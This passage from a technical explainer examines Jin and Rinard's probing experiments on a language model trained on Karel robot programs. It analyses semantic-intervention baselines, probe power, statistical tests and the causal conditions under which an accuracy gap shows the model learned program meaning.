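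Jin and Rinard used two reassignments, which they call flip and adversarial:

| Command in the text | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | move | turn left |

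The adversarial version leaves the five commands with only three meanings, so it isn't a simple exchange. Four of the five now turn the robot, up from two in the original.

### A worked example by counting

A small invented example shows how large the gap can be. A robot always starts facing north, and its programs consist of the commands R (turn right), L (turn left) and M (move). All programs of a given length are equally likely, and the probe predicts the robot's final heading.

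Suppose first that the model stores only the tokens. A capable probe can learn to execute the commands under either meaning, so its accuracy is 100% both times and the gap is 0.

A weak probe also shows no gap if the record has one slot for each command and L and M swap meanings. We can turn the best linear probe for the original headings into an exactly as accurate probe for the new ones by swapping the weights it gives to L and M in every slot. The accuracy stays the same because swapping L and M in the programs leaves all of them equally likely. A linear probe can't add up the turns properly, but this lowers its accuracy equally under both meanings.

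Now suppose that the model stores only the true heading. The original probe still gets 100%. The new probe sees the old heading and has to guess the new one, and the best it can do is choose the most common new heading for each old one. With L and M exchanged, the nine programs of length 2 work out as follows:

| Old heading | Programs | New headings | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
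| North | RL, LR, MM | east, east, south | east | 2 of 3 |
| East | RM, MR | north, north | north | 2 of 2 |
| South | RR, LL | south, north | south or north | 1 of 2 |
| West | LM, ML | west, west | west | 2 of 2 |

From the hidden state alone, a probe can reach an accuracy of at most 7/9, or 77.8%. For example, the program MM used to leave the robot facing north, but now it turns the robot left twice and leaves it facing south. A probe can't tell MM apart from RL, which also used to end facing north but now ends facing east.

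At length 1, the old headings for R, L and M are east, west and north, and the new ones are east, north and west. Each old heading goes with exactly one new heading, so the new probe can still reach 100%. At length 3, there are 27 programs. Seven leave the robot facing north under the old meanings, and six of these contain one R, one L and one M, so they also leave it facing north under the new meanings. For each of the other three old headings, the best guess at the new heading is right for three programs. Guessing the new heading from the old one is therefore right for at most 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 of the 27 programs, or 55.6%.

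| Program length | Tokens stored, L and M exchanged | Only heading stored, L and M exchanged | Only heading stored, R and L exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.9% | 100% |

The bound for swapping the meanings of L and M approaches 25% as programs get longer, because the old heading becomes almost useless for predicting the new one.

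At length 2, the model supplies the heading entirely and the original probe only reads it off, so it would be wrong to credit the model with only the 22.2-point gap and the probe with the other 77.8 points. The new probe does fairly well because the two headings are related. At length 1, they are so closely related that there is no gap.

### When the new labels follow from the old ones

If R and L trade meanings instead, the new heading is the old one with east and west swapped. A probe for the new heading only has to swap those two labels, so the best possible accuracy is 100% at every length. The gap is zero whether the model stores the heading, the tokens or both, so the test can't distinguish these cases.

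This changes if the starting heading varies. The new heading is the same as the old one after an even number of turns and the opposite after an odd number. When every robot starts facing north, the old heading is enough to tell which case applies, because the robot faces north or south after an even number of turns and east or west after an odd number. With random starts, the old heading is no longer enough, so if the model stores only the current heading, a probe can predict the new one with at most 5/9 (55.6%) accuracy at length 2.

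But if the hidden state also contains the starting heading, a capable probe can combine the two headings and get back to 100%. A linear probe can't, for the same reason it can't add up turns. So when the starting heading varies, exchanging R and L may produce a gap for a linear probe that shrinks or disappears for an MLP.

An experimenter can check for this problem before training any probe by tabulating the old and new labels for her dataset, picking the most common new label for each old one, and counting how often that choice is right. Jin and Rinard did a similar calculation in the 2023 version to test whether a probe that predicted the robot's next heading was merely extrapolating from its current one. Three of the five commands leave the heading unchanged, so always guessing "unchanged" should be right about 60% of the time. Fitting the best rule directly to the test data gave an upper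 bound of 62.2%. When a probe had the current heading right, a probe for the next heading was 68.4% accurate, more than the current heading alone could explain.

If the bound for the semantic intervention is near 100%, the experimenter should choose different meanings. The table should also include anything else that the model probably stores, such as the starting heading, or the bound will make the test look more powerful than it is. Jin and Rinard designed their adversarial meanings to be as different from the original as possible. If the robot starts facing north and all five commands are equally likely, the true heading predicts the new one at most 80% of the time after a single command. This is because picking up a marker, putting one down and moving all leave the true heading at north, but under the adversarial meanings they lead to east, west and west.

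### When the model stores both the heading and the tokens

The counting example assumes that a model that stores the heading has discarded the tokens. But the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that real hidden states almost never lose the text completely. If the model stores both the heading and the tokens, a strong enough probe can ignore the heading, execute the tokens under the new meanings, and reach 100%. The gap then disappears even though the model encodes the heading perfectly.

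With a probe of unlimited power and unlimited data, the accuracy gap between the original and new headings would be zero for any model that stores its input losslessly. The test works in practice because reading a stored heading usually takes a less powerful probe, or fewer examples, than executing a list of commands. Suppose the hidden state has a direction for each heading and also stores each command separately. A linear probe can then read the original heading perfectly but can't reliably compute the new one from either the stored heading or the commands, so there is a gap. A large MLP might learn to execute the commands under their new meanings, which would eliminate the gap.

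Jin and Rinard argue that their baseline justifies using nonlinear probes, which would otherwise be more likely to give false positives. Their argument holds for false positives, since a probe that can execute a record under one meaning should be able to do so under another. But nonlinear probes also make false negatives more likely with this baseline. In one of their experiments, the gap under the flip meanings rose with the model's ability to write correct programs when they used a linear probe, but this effect disappeared with deeper probes. They point out that the new state is often just a reflection of the original one, so a deeper probe could learn to convert one into the other. A deeper probe that executed the commands itself would produce the same pattern, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It is therefore useful to run the test with several probe sizes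 and amounts of training data.

### How to read a gap, or the lack of one

A gap is evidence against a pure record, because a probe should recover both meanings equally well from a pure record. One suitable reassignment that produces a gap is enough to reject the hypothesis, even if others produce none. Jin and Rinard found gaps for both of their reassignments. But an experimenter who tries twenty reassignments and reports only the largest gap has the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study, so she should choose the reassignments in advance or report the results for all of them.

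The inference also assumes that the new labels are no harder to compute from a record than the old ones. Suppose nine out of ten commands are M. Under the original meanings, the robot rarely turns, so even a poor probe predicts its heading well. If L and M trade meanings, the robot turns at almost every step, and a probe with limited power may do worse on the new labels even though the model stores only tokens. Jin and Rinard later stated formal conditions to rule out this kind of gap.

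Even in a fair comparison, a gap between the two probes rules out only the possibility that the model records the commands and nothing else. The model may store both the commands and the heading, and the original probe may have used both. The gap also doesn't show that the model uses the heading to choose its next command. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says that their results are consistent with such use but that the experiments weren't designed to test it.

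A model may encode the heading even if there is no gap between the original and new accuracies. The new labels may be too easy to derive from the old ones, or the probe may be strong enough to compute the new headings from a record of the commands stored alongside the original heading. The experimenter can choose meanings that make the new labels harder to derive and use a weaker probe. If the original accuracy remains high and there is still no gap, it becomes more likely that the model stores only a record of the commands.

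## The grid-world program experiment

Jin and Rinard tested their baseline on programs because a program's meaning is exact and an experimenter can change it at will. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that the meaning of natural language is not accessible in this way.

### Karel and the training data

The robot's language is Karel, which Stanford developed in the 1970s to teach programming. The robot moves on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles, and a square can hold up to ten markers. Jin and Rinard left out loops and conditionals and kept the five basic commands. A "move" has no effect if an obstacle is in the way.

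Each of the 500,000 training examples uses a random program of six to ten commands and five random starting grids. Running the program on each grid gives five final grids. The text of an example is the five pairs of grids, with one token per square, followed by the program. The grids alone take up 640 tokens. The grids show where each robot starts and ends, but the text never includes the states in between, which the probes test for.

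The model has the CodeGen architecture and started from random weights. It learned to predict the next token. Training covered 2.5 billion tokens, close to six passes over the data, and took about eight days on one GPU. For the test, Jin and Rinard gave the model only the five pairs of grids and had it write a program by always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding). They counted a program as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids, even if it differed from the program that had produced them. The trained model got 92.4% of programs right, a measure they call generative accuracy.

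The 2023 version of the study had an easier setup. Its million training programs had one to eight commands, averaging 2.5, and the model reached 96.4%. Jin and Rinard used only a linear probe and probed only for the robot's heading.

In both versions, the model's programs were shorter on average than the random ones in its training data. In the 2023 version, they averaged about 1.6 commands. Random programs contain wasted steps, such as a right turn followed immediately by a left turn. Leaving these out while still reaching the goal seems to take some knowledge of what the commands do. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that greedy decoding explains part of the difference.

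### Three phases of training

The model went through three phases. In the first, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, its output was highly repetitive. In the second, it picked up the forms of the language and wrote varied programs that looked like solutions but mostly failed. It didn't learn to write working programs until the last phase.

Raw probe scores can be high during babbling because there is so little to predict. At one point, for example, the model wrote nine "pick marker" commands for every prompt. The flip semantics helps detect this because the original and flip labels are identical for programs without turns, so the difference between the two scores is zero. The measured flip gap was close to zero throughout this phase.

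The adversarial gap was noisy during babbling and often negative. Under the adversarial meanings, "pick marker" turns the robot right, so the same nine commands produce a new heading at every step. Jin and Rinard suggest that some sets of programs are easier to label under one meaning than the other. Both gaps were around zero in the middle phase and became clearly positive around the last phase.

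### What the probes predict

Jin and Rinard pair the hidden state from which the model chooses each command with the program state after that command. The model has not yet received the command as input, so to predict this "current" state, a probe needs information about both the robot's situation so far and the command the model is about to write.

Averaging the hidden states over all layers removes the need to pick a layer and the temptation to report the best of many scores. But the average can't show which layers contain the information, and it weakens a signal present in only some of them. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probed two pretrained coding models layer by layer and found that program properties were easiest to read from the middle layers.

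In the 2024 study, the probes predict three features of the program state: the robot's heading, its position, and whether it faces an obstacle. Semantic content is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

semantic content = (heading × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

For states after one command, the linear probe at the end of training got 46.7% of headings, 85.0% of positions and 73.7% of obstacle labels right, which gives a semantic content of 66.4. This score has no obvious chance level, because blind guessing gets 25% of headings right but its accuracy on positions and obstacles depends on the data. Obstacle accuracy stayed between 73.0% and 80.5% for every probe after one to eight commands, which would be unimpressive if most robots had a free square in front of them.

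The MLP-1 probe has 256 hidden units, and MLP-2 has one layer of 256 and another of 1,024. Jin and Rinard trained all the probes on 100,000 examples until they had nearly stopped improving. Both MLPs are powerful probes, much wider than Hewitt and Liang's MLP, which memorized fewer random tags when limited to ten hidden units. The long training makes it less likely that a gap appears only because the new probe had too little time to learn its labels.

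### Scores under three meanings

The following table traces one program under all three meanings for a robot that starts facing north, with no obstacles nearby. Positions are measured in squares from the start.

| Command in the text | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | turn right: faces east, at start | turn left: faces west, at start | move: faces north, 1 north |
| move | move: faces east, 1 east | move: faces west, 1 west | turn left: faces west, 1 north |
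| putMarker | put marker: faces east, 1 east | put marker: faces west, 1 west | turn left: faces south, 1 north |
| turnLeft | turn left: faces north, 1 east | turn right: faces north, 1 west | turn right: faces west, 1 north |
| pickMarker | pick marker: faces north, 1 east | pick marker: faces north, 1 west | turn right: faces north, 1 north |

At the end of training, semantic content for the current state was as follows. The gaps are the original score minus the alternative one.

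| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial | Flip gap | Adversarial gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| MLP-1 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| MLP-2 | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

All six gaps are positive, but the flip gap shrinks as the probes get deeper, probably because a deeper probe is better at converting the original state into its reflection. The reflection isn't perfect because the obstacles stay where they are, so the flipped robot may run into one that the original robot missed.

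The adversarial gap is larger because the new states are much less related to the original ones. It grows slightly from the linear probe to MLP-1, then halves for MLP-2, which scored only 3.2 points higher than MLP-1 on the original states but 9.4 points higher on the adversarial ones. Either MLP-2 was better at converting the original state into the new one, or it was better at executing a record of the commands. Jin and Rinard favour the first explanation, noting that MLP-1's adversarial gap was about the same for the current state as for states one and two commands ahead, as one would expect if the probe applied the same conversion each time.

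### What the p-values test

Jin and Rinard calculated the p-values that accompany the gaps by regressing the gap on generative accuracy across checkpoints from the second half of training. Each p-value is for the slope of that regression, so a low value means that the gap tended to change along with the model's ability to solve the task. The p-value doesn't test whether the gap at the end of training is larger than zero.

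The regressions are small. For a regression on *n* checkpoints, R² determines the test statistic:

*t*² = R² (*n* − 2) / (1 − R²)

One of the regressions has an R² of 55.8% and a p-value of 0.021, which together are consistent only with nine checkpoints. With nine checkpoints, R² has to exceed about 44% to be significant at the 5% level.

The study reports 30 such regressions, one for each combination of three probes, two alternative semantics and five program states, which range from two commands back to two commands ahead. Five have p-values of 0.05 or more. One of these is for MLP-2's adversarial gap on the current state, with *p* = 0.169 (an R² of about 25%). That gap is still 6.2 points, more than three times the same probe's flip gap. The high p-value means only that the gap didn't clearly rise with accuracy over those nine checkpoints.

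In the 2023 version, Jin and Rinard wrote that the alternative meanings "significantly degraded" the score for all five program states. That may well be a fair description of the curves they were discussing, which were for a linear probe on headings. It would be too strong as a statistical claim about the later, larger set of results. Some of the regressions miss the usual significance threshold, and the others test a different hypothesis.

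Even the significant results are weaker evidence than they look, because the nine checkpoints come from one training run and are not independent observations. Generative accuracy rises over the second half of training, so anything else that rises steadily, such as the total electricity used by the GPU, will correlate with it. The same problem affects the R² of 0.968 that the 2023 version reports between semantic content and generative accuracy. A direct test of the gap would resample the test programs many times and recompute the gap each time. Training several models from different random weights would be better still, but each model takes eight days to train.

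### The final grids in the prompt

The prompt gives the original meanings an advantage. It contains the five final grids, so whenever the model's program is correct, the prompt shows the state after the last command. A probe could learn to read that state from a record of the prompt, and perhaps to guess the states just before it fairly well. This works only for the original labels, because no grid shows where the robot would end up under the flip or adversarial meanings. A model that stored only the text could therefore produce a gap, and the gap would grow as the model improved and more of its programs were correct.

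Jin and Rinard ran an experiment that removes this advantage, although they had a different purpose, which was to see whether the model could interpret a program without knowing the goal. They replaced every final grid with an empty one and made the model follow the random reference programs instead of writing its own. The model can't foresee a random command, so its hidden states fit best with the state after the previous command, which it has already read. For that state, the original scores were 60.5, 79.8 and 82.5 for the three probes, very close to the current-state scores in the main experiment. The gaps were not so similar:

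| Probe | Flip gap, final grids shown | Flip gap, final grids hidden | Adversarial gap, final grids shown | Adversarial gap, final grids hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.9 | 0.7 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| MLP-1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| MLP-2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The flip gap almost disappears. Much of the gap in the main experiment probably came from the final grids, either because the probes read them or because the model used them to plan. The comparison is imperfect because the training data had no empty final grids, so the model may have processed these prompts differently.

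These results also show that a low p-value can accompany a small gap. With the final grids hidden, the linear probe's flip gap for the current state was only 0.4 points, but its regression on generative accuracy had an R² of 92.9% and *p* < 0.001.

The adversarial gap remains, and it is the study's best evidence that the language model encodes more than a record of the text. In a breakdown of the linear probe's results by program length and feature, most of the gap came from headings. After two commands, the gap was 25.4 points for headings, 3.6 for positions and 1.0 for obstacles.

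However, adversarial headings may simply be harder to predict. If all five commands are equally common, a probe that knows only the starting heading can get 60% of headings right after one command under the original meanings, but only 40% under the adversarial ones. After two commands, the figures are 44% and 36%. This 8-point difference is well short of 25.4 points, but a linear probe may also have more trouble computing headings from a record in which most commands are turns. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard themselves concluded that neither reassignment meets the requirements for a valid baseline.

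### Predicting states ahead

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states that the model had not reached yet. If the probes succeed, the hidden states carry information about commands still to come. The task is well defined because, under greedy decoding, the prompt determines what the model will write.

A probe could predict future headings by extrapolating from the current one. In the 2023 version, the best rule for doing this was 40.7% accurate for headings two commands ahead. The probe was 61.0% accurate in the cases where a probe had also predicted the current heading correctly. This margin of about 20 points was much larger than the 6-point margin for one command ahead.

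Extrapolation can't explain a margin of that size, but the final grids in the prompt might. The programs in that version averaged only 1.6 commands, so the state two commands ahead was often the final state, and the prompt shows the robot's heading in that state. Restricting the probe's score to cases with a correct current heading may also have selected easier programs. The hidden states seem to contain information about the future, but some of it may be about the goal given to the model rather than the route it was going to take.

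Jin and Rinard also compared the probes' scores on programs the model wrote itself with their scores when the model was made to follow the reference programs, with the final grids left in place. By the end of training, the scores were higher for the model's own programs, especially for current and future states. The hidden states thus fit the reference commands less well than the commands the model would have chosen. Some difference is unavoidable, because the model picks its next command from these same hidden states, whereas the reference program's next command is random.

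### Could the model be recalling states from training?

A model might also produce high probe scores by recalling grids it saw in training. If it had seen the result of "turn right, move", it could retrieve that result when the same two commands began a longer program. Jin and Rinard call this the retrieval hypothesis, and they chose the program lengths to test it. All training programs had at least six commands, so the training text never showed the result of running a shorter one. The test programs had one to ten commands.

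The table gives probe accuracy for some of the program lengths at the end of training, in percent.

| Commands so far | Results in training text | Heading, linear | Heading, MLP-2 | Position, linear | Position, MLP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 46.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 93.3 |
| 3 | no | 49.8 | 86.8 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| 5 | no | 51.5 | 87.1 | 60.1 | 74.9 |
| 6 | yes | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.9 | 73.6 |
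| 8 | yes | 51.7 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

Retrieval alone doesn't explain MLP-2's accuracy on headings, which is 87.1% after five commands and 87.6% after six. If it did, accuracy should be poor up to five commands and then jump. The linear probe's accuracy on headings does rise by 8.4 points, and Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model retrieves some headings. They suggest that retrieval helps most with features that are simple to compute, and that deeper probes depend on it less. The final grids could also contribute to the rise, because many programs end at around this length.

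Position accuracy falls almost steadily as programs get longer. Jin and Rinard regard this as typical of execution, where each step adds another chance of a mistake. But the task also gets harder for a probe that just guesses. If all commands are equally common, at least 80% of robots are still on their starting square after one command, compared with about 33% after five.

This test rules out recall by the model, but the probe could still have learned to execute the commands itself, because its training labels included states after one to five commands. The semantic intervention has to rule that out. By the end of training, the gaps for both alternative semantics were positive at the unseen lengths too. The flip gap was close to zero after one command and grew with each command up to the fifth, probably because the flipped state becomes harder to infer from the original one. It shrank after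 more than five commands, where a probe that relied on retrieved original states should have had a larger gap. With the final grids hidden, the linear probe's adversarial gap at the unseen lengths ranged from 4.9 to 14.1 points, and its flip gap from −0.1 to 1.5.

Literal recall is therefore a poor explanation of the results. The case against a pure record of the text is less secure because it depends heavily on the adversarial gap. If the model encodes only such a record, the harder labels may or may not be enough to explain why the gap is so large even without the final grids.

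### From a small model to large ones

Jin (2024) concluded from this line of work, in *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, that language models can learn the hidden variables behind their training text from next-word prediction alone. The Karel experiment supports this broad conclusion for conditions that favour such learning. Every program in the training data was correct and came with five examples of what it did, whereas programs on the internet rarely come with such a complete account of their effects. The programming language had five commands and no loops, and Jin told MIT News that its simplicity and the model's small size were limitations.

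A large pretrained model was trained on many languages and may handle a short program in several ways, some of which don't involve tracking the program's state. The Karel results can't show which of these it uses. High scores from the same probes on a large model wouldn't confirm the Karel results either, because the probes might be computing the answers themselves. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probes could read properties of the current program from the hidden states of both coding models well above chance. But on one of the test sets, SWE-Bench-Verified, more than 92% of the labels were positive because nearly all the code compiled. Predicting that a program compiles is also much less specific than predicting what it has done after each command.

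## When changed meanings make a fair baseline

The adversarial gap in the grid-world experiment may arise because the model stores the robot's true state, or because the adversarial labels are harder for a probe to compute. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard draw the whole experiment as a causal graph and derive two inequalities that an alternative semantics has to meet. When both hold, at least part of the gap must come from what the model learned in training.

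### Causal graphs, mediators and moderators

A structural causal model is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. In Jin and Rinard's introductory example, the weather affects the forecast, and the weather, the forecast and a late start to the morning all affect whether an employee brings an umbrella to work. The weather and the late start are exogenous, meaning that their causes are outside the graph. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Having no arrow from the weather to the late start, for example, means assuming that rain doesn't make people late.

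The forecast is a mediator because part of the weather's effect passes through it. We could measure that part by forcing the weather station to forecast sun every day, which researchers write as do(forecast = sun). If 80% of employees normally bring an umbrella when it rains, but only 30% would under the forced forecast, the effect through the forecast is 50 percentage points. Looking only at rainy days when the station happened to forecast sun could give a different result, because the rain may have been lighter on those days.

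The late start is a moderator because it changes the size of the forecast's effect. People who rush out without checking the forecast respond to it less. The weather doesn't cause the late start, so none of the weather's effect passes through it.

### From the robot's rules to the probe's accuracy

For the robot, the starting grid and the commands are exogenous, and each later state follows from the previous state and one command. The states between the starting and final grids are latent variables because they never appear in the training text. Working them out could still help a model predict the commands during training. If the robot is facing its final square from one square away just before the last command, that command is probably "move".

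The graph then continues through the experiment, so a single causal model covers both the process that produced the training text and the steps of probing. Jin regards this as the method's key innovation. The robot's rules affect the probe's accuracy through the text that the language model learns from, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that score it.

The aim is to measure the path through the language model while holding the other two fixed. Let acc(A, B) be the expected accuracy when the language model trains on text produced under rules A, and the probe trains and is scored on labels from rules B. Let M be the robot's true rules and M′ an alternative set. The indirect effect, meaning the effect through the language model, is:

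indirect effect = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

To measure it directly, the experimenter trains a second language model on programs for a robot that obeys M′, then probes both models for the states of the real robot. If the probe scores just as well on the second model, training on the real robot's programs gave the first model no advantage. The experimenter here changes the training data and looks for changes in the hidden states, whereas most causal studies of language models, as Jin and Rinard point out, edit the inputs or hidden states and look for changes in the output.

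The difficulty is the second language model, because retraining a large model for a baseline would be far too expensive. The semantic intervention baseline needs only a second probe:

gap = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

The gap and the indirect effect subtract different quantities from acc(M, M), so their values can differ widely. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Fair baseline | Harder labels |
|---|---|---|
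| acc(M, M) | 80 | 80 |
| acc(M, M′) | 60 | 55 |
| acc(M′, M) | 55 | 80 |
| acc(M′, M′) | 82 | 55 |
| Gap: acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) | 20 | 25 |
| Indirect effect: acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) | 25 | 0 |
| Reverse effect: acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′) | 22 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, both language models store only a record of the commands. A probe can execute that record with 80% accuracy under M and 55% under M′, whichever rules the language model trained on. The 25-point gap is larger than in the fair case, even though training on the real robot's programs contributed nothing to it.

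### The two inequalities

Jin and Rinard call M′ a valid baseline for M if it meets two conditions, which are easier to keep apart with names:

own-world: acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

cross-world: acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

The own-world inequality compares two language models when each is probed under the rules it was trained on, and the cross-world inequality compares them when each is probed under the other's rules. In both comparisons, states under M′ must be at least as easy to predict as states under M. Both inequalities fail in the "harder labels" column above.

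The proof takes one line for each inequality. Under the cross-world inequality, acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), so subtracting it from acc(M, M) leaves no more:

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

Under the own-world inequality, replacing acc(M′, M′) with acc(M, M) can only make the reverse effect smaller:

acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

The right-hand side is the gap in both cases, so the gap is a lower bound on both the indirect effect and the reverse effect. If the gap is positive, both effects are too. The proof in the paper's appendix is longer and has one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, but the result is correct.

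An experimenter who cares only about the language model she has needs just the cross-world inequality, because the own-world inequality concerns a language model that nobody has trained. Jin and Rinard require both inequalities so that the conclusion doesn't depend on which rules are treated as real and which as the baseline.

#### Rules that leave the text unchanged

A valid baseline can show a positive gap only if M′ would have produced different training text. If both sets of rules produce the same text, the two language models are interchangeable and both effects are zero. The gap is a lower bound on these effects, so it can't be positive.

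This excludes random-label control tasks. Random headings have no influence on the training text, so acc(M′, M′) is the same as acc(M, M′). The own-world inequality then requires the random labels to be at least as easy to predict as the real ones, but positive selectivity means they are harder. A control task can therefore measure how well a probe memorizes, but it can't isolate the language model's contribution, and Jin and Rinard warn that it can give biased estimates. The requirement is also difficult to meet for properties such as part of speech, because it is hard to imagine alternative rules for them.

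#### The probe as a moderator

The probe's size, its training settings and the amount of labelled data are moderators in this graph. They change the size of the indirect effect, but the effect doesn't pass through them. Jin and Rinard conclude that a positive effect under any one choice of settings is enough to show that the language model contributed, and they see this as a justification for complex probes. The inequalities compare accuracies for the same kind of probe, so an experimenter should use identical settings for M and M′. She should also allow for the number of settings she tried.

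### What symmetry guarantees

In their main experiment, Jin and Rinard kept the meanings of the marker commands and rotated the other three meanings in a cycle. The last column shows the inverse cycle, which they didn't use there.

| Command in the text | Original | Cycle | Inverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn right | turn right | turn left | move |
| turn left | turn left | move | turn right |
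| move | move | turn right | turn left |

The paper describes M and M′ as "clearly symmetric from a language modeling perspective" and concludes that the cycle is a valid baseline, without developing the argument further. Symmetry guarantees the own-world inequality, but it guarantees the cross-world inequality only for some reassignments.

Suppose that all the commands are equally likely, and take a language model trained in the cycle world, where "turn left" moves the robot. Now rename every command in its training text after what it does. "Turn left" becomes "move", "move" becomes "turn right", and "turn right" becomes "turn left". The renamed text follows exactly the same distribution as text about the real robot. A language model that starts from random weights has no idea what "move" means in English, so the names make no difference to what it can learn. The expected accuracy of a probe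 for the cycle world's own states must therefore be the same as for the real robot:

acc(M′, M′) = acc(M, M)

The own-world inequality holds with equality, and the same argument works for any permutation of equally likely commands.

Next, probe the cycle-world model for the real robot's states. Where its text reads "turn left", the label has the robot turning left. Renaming changes the text to "move", but the label still has the robot turning left. In the same way, "turn right" now goes with a move and "turn left" with a right turn. These are the meanings in the last column of the table, so:

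acc(M′, M) = acc(M, inverse of M′)

If the reassignment swaps two commands, such as "move" and "turn left", it is its own inverse. The cross-world inequality then also holds with equality, and the gap exactly equals both effects. For a cycle, the inequality requires the real model's hidden states to be at least as useful for predicting states under the cycle as under its inverse, which renaming commands doesn't guarantee.

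#### How much the missing step matters

An experimenter can check the condition without a second language model by training one more probe on the same hidden states, with labels from the inverse cycle. If this probe is no more accurate than the probe for the cycle, the cross-world inequality holds. The original accuracy minus the new probe's accuracy also gives the indirect effect itself, with the cycle world as the baseline.

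Even without this check, a positive reported gap for the cycle shows that training on the real robot's programs gave the language model some advantage, because by the renaming argument the gap equals the indirect effect measured against the inverse-cycle world. Only the size of that advantage over a model from the cycle world remains unknown.

The two cycles probably give similar accuracies anyway, because they are mirror images. Reflecting every grid from east to west and swapping "turn left" with "turn right" keeps the robot's true rules the same but turns each cycle into the other. If reflected grids are as likely as the originals, the only remaining difference is that the model reads each row of squares in the opposite order. This could affect what it learns, but it's hard to see why the effect would be large.

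Jin and Rinard also repeated the experiment with "move" and "turn left" swapped, and got nearly the same results as for the cycle. Renaming guarantees both inequalities for a swap, so these results are the clearest evidence in the paper.

The argument fails if one command is much more common than another, because the renamed text would no longer look like the real text. It also applies only to expected accuracy, averaged over many training runs. A particular language model might happen to store "turn left" more clearly than "move", which could produce a small gap by chance.

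### Confounds in the earlier experiment

Jin and Rinard criticize their earlier grid-world design because the prompt showed the language model the final grids and because the adversarial meanings turned commands with no effect on the probed features into commands that changed them.

The renaming argument helps explain why both matter. Jin and Rinard's adversarial version gives the five commands only three meanings, so no renaming could turn adversarial text into text about the real robot. The task would also be different for a language model trained in the adversarial world. "Pick marker" and "turn left" would both turn the robot right, so it would be impossible to tell from the grids which of them a program had used. The own-world inequality could easily fail, because more of the commands change the heading.

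The flip meanings only swap left and right turns, so they would pass the renaming test if the text used for probing were neutral. But the final grids, and the programs written to reach them, favoured the original labels.

In the later experiment, Jin and Rinard probed the language model on random programs and replaced the final grid in the prompt with a copy of the starting grid. For most random programs, this copy is wrong under any of the meanings, so it doesn't obviously favour one set of labels. But it makes the prompt odd, because a program of up to 15 commands supposedly changes nothing. In training, the model would have seen such a prompt only when a program brought the robot and the markers back to where they started. This unfamiliarity may have lowered accuracy under both the original and the new meanings.

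### Bound and free states

Jin and Rinard call a latent state bound if every causal model that fits the training data gives it the same value, and free if its value differs between these models. The comparison covers only a chosen class of causal models, such as all acyclic models with the same variables.

They illustrate a free state with a training set that contains just one program. One possible explanation of the program is that "put marker" puts down a marker and "turn right" turns the robot right. Another is that "put marker" makes the robot jump to a random location, and "turn right" brings it back, puts down a marker and then turns it right. Both explanations lead to the same final grid, but the robot's location after "put marker" differs between them. That state is free because the training data is consistent with both.

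In the experiment, the states after 6 to 10 commands count as bound because the training text showed the results of programs of those lengths. The programs used for probing had 1 to 15 commands, so the states after 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 commands are free. The paper gives the lengths of the training programs as 6 to 10 in one place and 5 to 9 in another, but only 6 to 10 fits its list of bound states.

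Calling these states bound also relies on an assumption that can't be literally true. Jin and Rinard assume that the language model saw every combination of starting grid and program, because the training corpus had a million samples. But five commands make about 12.2 million programs of 6 to 10 commands, even before counting the grids. Strictly speaking, a causal model could fit all the training data and still make an exception for a program missing from it. The distinction is therefore between lengths for which the training text included results and those for which it didn't.

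An experimenter can train a probe on one kind of state and score it on the other, which gives four measurements:

| Probe trained on | Scored on bound states | Scored on free states |
|---|---|---|
| Bound states | Deductive knowledge | Inductive bias |
| Free states | Deductive bias | Inductive knowledge |

The two kinds of knowledge measure how much a probe can extract when it is trained and tested on the same kind of state. The two kinds of bias measure how well the probe transfers from one kind of state to the other. For inductive bias, the probe is trained on states at lengths where the language model's training text showed results, then tested on free states, at lengths where the text never showed them. If the probe succeeds, the language model probably encodes both kinds in a similar way. For deductive bias, the probe is trained on the free states and tested on whether its readings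 agree with the results the training text showed.

### Raw and mediated scores

Jin and Rinard report two scores for each measurement. The raw score is the probe's accuracy on the true states, and the mediated score is the raw score minus the accuracy of a probe for the cycle's states. They used a linear probe, an MLP-1 and an MLP-2, with hidden layers of the same sizes as before. By the end of the language model's training, the mediated scores were positive for all three probes on all four measurements.

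The kind of knowledge with the higher raw score has the lower mediated score. The figures are approximate percentages, and the last column is the raw score minus the mediated one.

| Measurement | Probe | Raw | Mediated | Accuracy under the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive knowledge | MLP-1 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Deductive knowledge | MLP-2 | 51 | 15 | 36 |
| Inductive knowledge | MLP-1 | 52 | 4 | 48 |
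| Inductive knowledge | MLP-2 | 58 | 7 | 51 |

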